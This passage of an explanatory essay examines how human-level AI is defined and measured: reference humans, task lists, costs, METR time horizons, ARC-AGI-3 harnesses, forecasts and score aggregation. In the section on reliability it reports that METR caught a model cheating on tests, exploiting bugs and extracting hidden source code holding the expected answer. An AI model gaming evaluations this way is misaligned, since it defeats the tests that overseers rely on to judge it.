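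The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a chapter published by the OECD, warns that tests made for people can also mislead when given to AI, because they are designed to distinguish between people or to judge a person's fitness for something. Test-makers have no reason to include a question that everyone would answer correctly. A written driving test covers road signs, but not whether the candidate can tell a dog from a plastic bag, because the examiner can safely assume that a human can. A machine might answer every question about road signs correctly and still confuse the two.

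People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, so a few tests give a fair idea of the rest. This assumption is much less safe for AI. The Center for AI Safety reports that current models finish some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but cannot transcribe music or test a real-time game, tasks that a skilled professional does quickly. A list of abilities for AI would therefore have to include many that a human test can leave out.

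### Physical skill, learning and social roles

The lists differ most over a few kinds of ability, and designers leave some of them out simply because they are hard to test.

| Ability | Employment test | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Mental faculties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | included | left out | left out | mostly left out |
| Learning a job over months | included | left out | left out | only as memory and learning |
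| Dealing with clients and colleagues | included | left out | left out | mostly left out |

A measure of human-level intelligence, as opposed to human-level labour, can reasonably leave out physical skill, because a person who becomes paralysed does not become less intelligent. Nilsson's test includes physical skill because many jobs are physical. Foresight Institute's *AI*, an older assessment, treated Nilsson's test as much harder than even the "Woz test", in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. It described any robot of the time as unlikely to come close to passing either test.

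Robots have improved since then, though how much depends on where they work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical work tasks in the United States, but mostly in limited settings and rarely at a competitive cost. Driving and warehouse work score high, while nursing and general repair score low because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled environments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that robots struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving vehicles as a notable exception. A robot that can make coffee in a laboratory kitchen may therefore be unable to do so in a stranger's house.

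Learning on the job differs from the other abilities on the list because it determines what a system can do beyond them. A thousand specialised machines could in principle pass Nilsson's employment test together even if none of them could learn a new trade, but he argued for building general systems that people could teach to do any of the jobs.

A GDPval task comes with all the context needed to do it. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. New employees also struggle with vague instructions, but usually less after six months, and a test of a single request cannot measure that improvement.

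Staff at Epoch tested AI on their own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, to get closer to the conditions of real employment. Much of this work requires gathering context first. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65 per cent for the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later round with newer versions of both, in which none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results suggest that a model can score well on self-contained tasks and still fall short of what an employer expects, but they come from a single research organisation and are weak evidence about law firms or hospitals.

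Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index covers tutoring, managing a team or negotiating with a client. This is a serious omission because Anthropic found that most tasks that neither robots nor language models can yet do are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack. Machines may acquire some of the skills that interpersonal work requires, such as noticing that a pupil is confused. But a manager also needs the authority to promise a pay rise, which skill can't provide.

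### When being human is the advantage

Two surveys of AI researchers, in 2016 and 2022, asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because some roles require a person, respondents were told to ignore aspects of a task where being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as "being accepted as a jury member". AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) reproduces this definition. Under it, a machine that weighs evidence as well as any juror counts as human-level at the task even if courts don't allow it on a jury.

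AI Impacts also imagines that machines can do a waiter's job but a few customers still prefer a human, so some human waiters keep their jobs. It argues that this would make little difference, and that a definition requiring machines to replace people entirely is too strict.

In another of its examples, AI replaces every hairdresser by giving haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but very cheap. If this does not count as human-level, machines could replace all human workers without reaching the human level. Counting it requires a limit on how much worse the haircuts can be. AI Impacts rejects treating a machine as human-level whenever buyers prefer it, because many existing machines would qualify.

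The two examples show that whether a machine replaces people is a poor test of whether it matches their abilities. Some waiters keep their jobs even though the machine may be just as good as they are, while all the hairdressers lose theirs to a machine that is worse.

The haircut problem already arises in GDPval. A second group of experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional, and they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. GDPval counts such work as a failure, though an employer in a hurry might accept it.

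Excluding the advantage of being human is harder in some jobs than in others. GDPval's blind comparisons largely remove it, since graders who don't know who wrote a report can't prefer it for having a human author. A blind comparison isn't possible for waiters, because customers can see who is serving them. In therapy or teaching, it may be unclear whether people prefer a human because the human does the work better or because they want a human. A defender of AI could dismiss almost any failure in these jobs as a preference for humans, so anyone who uses the exclusion should say in advance which tasks it covers.

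### Abilities that no human has

A list of abilities drawn from human jobs or human tests leaves out anything humans cannot do, such as seeing bacteria with the naked eye or reading a million documents overnight. Dietrich and colleagues think AI research should aim to complement people rather than replicate them, and note that people almost always solve problems with the help of tools or other people. If that is the aim, the most valuable abilities of an AI could be the ones missing from a human list.

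This is a good objection to using human-equivalence to measure how useful or powerful AI is, but a weaker one to the claim that a machine is human-equivalent, which means only that it is at least as good as a human at what humans do. AI Impacts expects the first machine to meet that standard for all human abilities to be far better than people at many things. It also considers a looser standard, under which a machine only has to be competitive with a human and can have some superhuman talents and some missing skills. But a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, so a microscope might already be "super-human" by this standard.

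### Fixing the list in advance

Another reply is to give up the attempt to cover everything and name a definite set of tasks before the test. The set could be knowledge work, meaning office and professional work that deals mainly in information, or something narrower, such as the tasks in software engineering jobs. If T is the list and sₜ is the score on task t, the claim becomes

(number of tasks t in T with sₜ(S, C) ≥ sₜ(H, C)) ÷ (number of tasks in T) ≥ p

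where p is the share of tasks the system has to pass, for example 80 per cent. A tester can check this claim and find that it is false, which is hardly possible with "everything a human can do".

The person making the claim still has to decide how to weight the tasks. This formula weights them equally, but a small job and a large one may differ greatly in value. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in the first round, but these accounted for only 1.2 per cent of the total price.

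The list also needs a date. Mazeika and colleagues recall that when electronic calculators replaced human calculators, the workers retrained for tasks the machines could not do. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people currently do for pay, tasks will keep dropping off the list as machines take them over. AI could then do nearly all the work of 2018 and still fall short of the charter's definition in 2040.

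Developers can train their systems on the tasks in a fixed list, which is why the Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. Fixed lists also go out of date. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 per cent of GDPval tasks assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can probably write more easily if it can look up what happened.

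The main drawback is that the result applies only to what is on the list. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could complete every project in the Remote Labor Index and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. Anyone who concludes that AI has reached the human level at knowledge work in general has to show that the chosen tasks are a fair sample of it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both cover a wide range of digital work, but in February 2026 their top scores were 70 percentage points apart.

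## Cost, time and tools allowed

Two people who agree on the reference human and the list of tasks can still disagree about whether a machine has matched that human. One may allow the machine any amount of money and time, while the other limits it to a worker's wage and a working day.

### Any cost and human cost

AI Impacts distinguishes two common meanings of "human-level". In the first, an AI is human-level if it can do what a human does, regardless of cost or speed. In the second, it must be able to replace the human, so it has to be as cheap and work in the same situations.

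AI Impacts thinks the any-cost meaning matters for predicting how people will respond to human-level AI, and whether such an AI would acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. An AI that steals its computing power does not have to be cheaper than a worker. The human-cost meaning matters for predicting whether AI will replace workers, make the economy grow very fast, or turn legitimate AI development into an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

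Suppose that a worker earns $40 an hour and an AI system does the same work, equally well and equally fast, for $2,000 an hour. The system is human-level if any cost is allowed, but not if it must cost no more than the worker. Few employers would replace the worker with it, but a government that badly wanted the work done in secret could easily pay $80,000 for a 40-hour week. A company that needed a thousand such workers for 2,000 hours each would pay $4 billion for the AI instead of $80 million for people, so the system would do little to speed up the economy.

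If a system costs 50 times a worker's wage, it will match that wage in about 5.6 years if its price halves every year, or about 1.7 years if its price falls tenfold every year. AI Impacts noted that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short delay. But some do cost more, and an early human-level system might too, so AI Impacts concluded that nobody can usefully infer how long the delay would be.

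An hourly price is also misleading when the system and the person work at different speeds. If the $2,000-an-hour system worked 50 times as fast as the person, each job would cost the same from either, and the system would be human-level at human cost.

Whether a human or an AI is cheaper can also depend on the size of the budget. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI buy the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each one per cent of speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models tried to improve on a record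 from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. METR calls the human figure very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a skilled person's eight-hour day costs $1,200, half the median figure. This comparison does not show whether AI costs more than a person for the same work, because nobody knows how much human work the $2,400 replaced, and OpenAI does not pay list prices to run its own models.

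The human's cost also depends on what is counted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the people who tested the foundation's puzzle games cost about $12.78 per game before bonuses. Most of that pays for their time and willingness to take part. The electricity needed to power a brain for the same period would cost about 0.067 cents, roughly 19,000 times less. The wage is the right figure for an employer, but the energy cost is arguably fairer for comparing a brain with a computer.

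### Time allowed

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed building the time allowance into the definition of AGI. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects in pictures and answering trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at taking exams, writing short articles and doing most tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or making scientific discoveries. Ngo thought the systems that existed in 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

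Ngo's definition of t-AGI limits the human's time but not the machine's time or computing power, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. A t-AGI can therefore cost far too much to meet a threshold that requires human-level performance at human cost.

Ngo also adds the number of people to the definition. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together for time t, and he usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI. Specifying n makes clear whether the threshold is one expert or all of humanity working together.

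One commenter on Ngo's post objected that an expert's one-second answer may depend on years of study. The physicist Edward Witten can answer questions about string theory in a moment because of intuitions built up over a career. The commenter had spent a month or two working out how to think about an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and could then respond at once to suggestions nobody had made before. Ngo replied that the month of study is part of the task, so the work calls for a one-month AGI. That is reasonable, but anyone using the definition then has to decide when to start timing the human. The commenter also doubted that tasks of equal length are equally hard for AI, and expected AI to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon but believed a month of original lidar research would need new algorithms.

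In 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems in a test called RE-Bench. The best agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead when both had eight. Someone reporting only one of these time budgets could therefore have declared either side the winner. The agents of 2024 are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of which side would win now.

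METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, makes the length of the task the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task duration, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds at a given rate. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The AI agent gets six runs at each task. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

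p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

where p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human time t, and b describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals H.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do by how long they take people. People often mistake it for how long an AI can work on its own, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one.

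*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for a series of models. They rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last figure stretched from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. METR (2026) also had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks when it enlarged its task set in January.

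METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Ngo guessed in 2023, very roughly, that AI was six or seven years away from staying coherent over several days. Progress on METR's tasks has been much faster, though Ngo's guess was about most cognitive tasks, and METR's are mainly technical ones that a computer can score.

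The same update found that models were weaker on tasks where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons look shorter on ordinary work too. At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that take a human two to four hours in October 2026, and 35 per cent of those that take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If the success rate falls steadily as tasks get longer, the agents' 50% horizon on this work is no more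 than about four hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that at 80 per cent reliability, time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those based on real work at OpenAI and Google. METR had already warned that horizons would vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. But someone who hears "a week's work" is likely to imagine a week at the office, so Naam's figures are a better objection to how people read the chart than to the measurements in it.

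### How reliable, and by which rules

The 50% horizon is a generous standard, because few employers would keep a worker who failed at half the jobs they took on. METR also reports a much shorter 80% horizon. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 3 hours in Lee's list comes from METR's later set of tasks. With the values from the posts, b in the formula is about 0.8, and the curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, since measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short, so the half-minute figure only illustrates how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

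The gap was even wider in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 per cent reliability and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of nearly fourteen to one. METR later corrected a calculation error, which lowered the first figure to about 12 hours.

Which success rate matters depends largely on how easily someone can check the work. If an attempt costs $10 and checking it costs $30, each accepted result costs $80 at a success rate of 50 per cent and $50 at 80 per cent. Either could be well below a human's fee. These figures hold only if a failed attempt is worth repeating, which is often not the case. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so on many tasks a second attempt would have wasted money. Even an 80 per cent success rate is useless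 if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one before it causes harm, such as a bridge collapse.

A time horizon also depends on what the tester counts as success. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

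| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. Its upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

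METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which suits an employer who wants honest work. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it fairly. Counting cheating as success may overstate what the model can do, though someone worried about a system breaking out of its restrictions would want to know about the skill the cheating took. For this model, the choice of scoring rule changed the measured time horizon by a factor of more than 20, which is over four doublings.

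### Tools and memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules for themselves. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Each score was obtained with a different harness, the software around a model in a test, including its tools and memory.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote as it played. The Provider Adapter harness let it keep its private reasoning from one request to the next, and used compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so that the model can keep using it. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but ARC Prize's results for four of the six settings show that this hardly matters.

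| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less.

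OpenAI had explained the likely reason five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same explanation.

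Whether the higher score is the fair one depends on what counts as equal conditions. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that deletes the model's thoughts seems to handicap it. But ARC Prize wants one simple interface for every company's models and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both scores. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, while the adapter probably gives a model memory closer to a human player's.

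More help would instead favor the model over the human players. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built a small set of programs for each game, such as a maze solver. The human players had no such tools, not even a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

The comparison is misleading when headlines leave out the test conditions. TNW admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

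ARC Prize also says that Astra "matched and surpassed human parity" in the number of moves it needed. In the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That baseline is the median for only those people who completed the level. Parity here means efficiency at these games with the adapter's memory, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Being able to write things down matters just as much for a model that has no other tools. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and found that GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of only about three minutes. The questions came from 43 benchmarks in different fields, so the figure is not directly comparable with METR's. A person who had to answer without thinking first would presumably do much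 worse too.

### What wording does to forecasts

A forecast of human-level AI depends on all these choices. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers define "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a strict human-cost definition. The surveys also ask about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption.

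*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first. The survey assigned the two questions to respondents at random, so differences between the two groups are very unlikely to explain the gap. The wording and the preceding questions probably explain most of it. People asked about full automation had first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon, which may have made the obstacles more vivid.

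Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, also has two questions. The "weakly general AI" question requires a system to pass a handful of tests, including a typed Turing test and a video game. The "first general AI system" question requires more, including passing a two-hour Turing test and having a robot assemble a model car. In July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, but they chose which questions to answer, so the gap is weaker evidence about the effect of wording than if they had been randomly assigned.

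The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive, using the same definition for both groups. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI has to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events.

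| Event | Respondents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Experts, 2026 | 2050 |
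| The same | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047 |

The 18-year gap between Metaculus's later date and the one from the institute's experts is much harder to interpret, because both the definition and the respondents changed. The Metaculus definition requires a robot, which should make it harder to meet, but the institute's requires near-top performance in every occupation on its list, which should make it harder still. The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. A forecaster who agrees with that figure, and gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, gives it only a 40 per cent chance overall of arriving by 2050.

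Forecasts became much more urgent in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three of the most alarmed forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, Paul Christiano sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months, and Ajeya Cotra says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Each forecast is about a different event. A disaster could happen without superintelligence, and an intelligence explosion could begin well before it produced any.

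In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post about the same forecasts, Zvi distinguishes an AI that can fully automate AI research from one that can do all digital tasks. He puts the chance of the first in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. This is compatible with the Metaculus date of 2032, since an AI that automates AI research need not be able to assemble a model car, as the Metaculus question requires.

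## Combining many abilities into one verdict

If people agree on the reference human, the list of abilities and the test conditions, testing gives them one score for each ability. A claim of general human-equivalence needs a single yes or no, so they must also choose a rule for combining the scores, and two reasonable rules can give opposite answers.

### Profiles and dominance

A system's ability profile is the list of its scores, one for each ability. One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. An aggregation rule turns a profile into one result.

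If one profile dominates another, we can compare them without choosing weights. The dominant profile does at least as well under every rule in which a higher score on one ability never lowers the result, and this includes all ordinary averages.

One AI model sometimes beats another on every benchmark in a set. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reproduces Google's results for four models on 17 benchmarks, from mathematics contests to reading charts. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17, so it ranks higher however the benchmarks are weighted. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 16 and lost on a programming test by 76.2 to 76.3. Strictly speaking, it does not dominate GPT-5.1, though hardly anyone would give that test enough weight for a tenth of a point to change the ranking. Google selected the benchmarks, and a rival might have picked some on which its own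 model did better.

A machine is usually better than a human at some abilities and worse at others. Suppose a test covers three abilities, and the reference human scores 100 on each while a system scores 180, 120 and 40. The system is ahead on two and behind on one, so whether it counts as human-equivalent depends on the rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | System's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
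| Average | 113 | passes |
| At least 100 on most abilities | 2 of 3 | passes |
| Geometric mean | 95 | fails |
| Weakest score | 40 | fails |

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so doubling one score exactly makes up for halving another. Under the average, the 100 points by which the system leads on two abilities outweigh the 60 it lacks on the third.

Whether the system passes also depends on the weights. If the first two abilities have equal weight, the system's weighted average is high enough to pass as long as the third ability has less than about 45 per cent of the total weight.

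### Why averages depend on units

The human scores 100 on everything in this example because the testers used the human as the unit. They could just as well have used the system, which would then score 100 on everything, while the human would score 56, 83 and 250, an average of 130. The system wins by 13 per cent when the human is the unit, but the human wins by 30 per cent when the system is the unit, even though their performance is the same in both cases.

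Measuring a single ability differently can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the first score is the area of the largest square pattern the system can memorise, relative to the human's. If the testers record the pattern's width instead, the system's score falls from 180 to 134, because the width of a square is the square root of its area. The average then drops to 98, and the system fails.

The geometric mean is more consistent, because it gives the same verdict whether the human or the system is the unit. The system scores 95 when the human is set to 100, and the human scores 105 when the system is set to 100. But the system's score falls from 95 to 86 when the testers switch from area to width, so the result still depends on how they measure each ability.

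None of these changes affects whether the system passes or fails on each ability, provided that better performance still earns a higher score. The system remains ahead on two abilities and behind on one. The drawback is that a pass-or-fail test ignores the size of the gap, so a system that scores 99 on its weakest ability fails just as one that scores 5 does.

### How often one profile dominates another

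Requiring a system to be at least as good as a human at everything avoids arguments about weights and units, but it is a very demanding standard when the list is long. To see how demanding, take two profiles at random from the same population and suppose that the abilities are unrelated and there are no ties. The first profile has a one-half chance of being ahead on any given ability, so its chance of being ahead on all n of them is (1/2)ⁿ. The second profile has the same chance. The chance that one of them dominates the other is therefore

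2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ

For three abilities this is 25 per cent. For ten it is 1 in 512, or about 0.2 per cent.

Positive correlation makes dominance more common, because someone who is ahead on one ability is more likely to be ahead on others. If the correlation is perfect, one profile always dominates. An intermediate case is a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of abilities, with scores that follow a bell curve. The lead on each ability then behaves like a random number for that ability minus a random number shared by all abilities. One side is ahead on every ability only if the shared number is the smallest or largest of the n + 1 numbers, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1).

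| Number of abilities | Chance of dominance, unrelated abilities | Chance of dominance, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |

Even when abilities are fairly strongly correlated, in most pairs of ten-ability profiles neither profile wins under every rule. A human and a machine are not random draws from one population, so the table does not predict how often one will dominate the other. It does show that when the list of abilities is long, it is normal for two profiles to be incomparable, as the marathon runner and the weightlifter are.

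### Why the first human-level system would be superhuman

If the threshold requires a system to match humans on every ability, the system will pass only when its weakest ability reaches human level. By then it will probably be far ahead on the others. In the example, the weakest score has to grow from 40 to 100, a factor of 2.5. If all three scores grow at the same rate, the other two will reach 450 and 300.

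The rule also changes the date at which the system reaches human level. If every score doubles each year, the average has already passed the human's, the geometric mean will pass it within a month, and the weakest score will take about 16 months. The first ability passed the human level about ten months ago, so the last will reach it more than two years after the first.

Real abilities improve at different rates. Developers may concentrate on the weakest, and some of the stronger ones may hit a ceiling once the system answers every question correctly. But even if the system's first two abilities stopped improving today, they would finish at 180 and 120, and the system would still be well above the human on one of them.

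Some of this lead already exists. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 was much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics and had far more knowledge than any human, but could not retain new memories between sessions. A later model that retained memories as well as a person does would presumably keep both advantages.

AI Impacts therefore warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies. If the third ability in the example is identifying smells, a system could take over most office work with its score still at 40. Anyone who waited for a score of 100 before preparing for job losses would be too late.

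### The ten-ability score

*A Definition of AGI* makes the most detailed attempt to turn a human-like profile into one number. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy based on more than a century of research into how test scores correlate. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and many narrow skills are at the bottom. The paper adapts ten broad abilities for AI and makes each worth 10 per cent of the total score.

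| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
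| Long-term memory storage | learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero out of ten for memory storage, which was tested with questions that most people would find easy, such as recalling the main conflict in a film they watched last weekend. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from mathematics and from being able to handle images and sound.

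The total is an average, but the cap on each ability makes it behave differently from the average in the three-ability example. A model that does arithmetic a million times faster than a person gets no extra points to offset a poor memory. With the same kind of cap, the system that scored 180, 120 and 40 would count as 100, 100 and 40, so it would average 80 and fail. A model can reach 100 per cent only by getting full marks on all ten abilities, so the average and the weakest score give the same verdict on whether it has reached 100 per cent, but different measures of how far below that it is.

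*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a total below 100 per cent can be misleading. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so the paper recommends reporting the whole profile alongside the total. Khoja, one of its co-authors, estimates a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A model could pass that mark with full marks for nine abilities and little more than half marks for the tenth, whereas a score of 100 per cent requires full marks for all ten.

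Even the full score sets an unusual human standard, because it represents a person who has mastered everything on the list. Khoja and Hiscott report that people average 88.9 per cent on part of a spatial reasoning test on which GPT-5 scored 70.8. If other abilities show a similar pattern, many of the well-educated adults in the definition would score below 100 per cent.

The weights are also a matter of judgment. Even equal weights for the ten broad abilities lead to odd results among the narrower skills within them. For example, planning is worth one point, and so is moving a mouse pointer quickly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, credits this definition with a list of abilities that its proponents cannot revise to suit themselves, but adds that the weights and the aggregation rule remain discretionary.

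*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory as *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out motor skills, but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score. The other half is the average of four mental abilities. A system that scored 90 on every mental ability and zero on the sensorimotor part would get 45, so the theory alone does not determine a system's total.

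The 57 per cent score measures GPT-5 and is a poor guide to the models that have replaced it. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A paper from that November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still relied on the 2025 figures.

### Penalising uneven profiles

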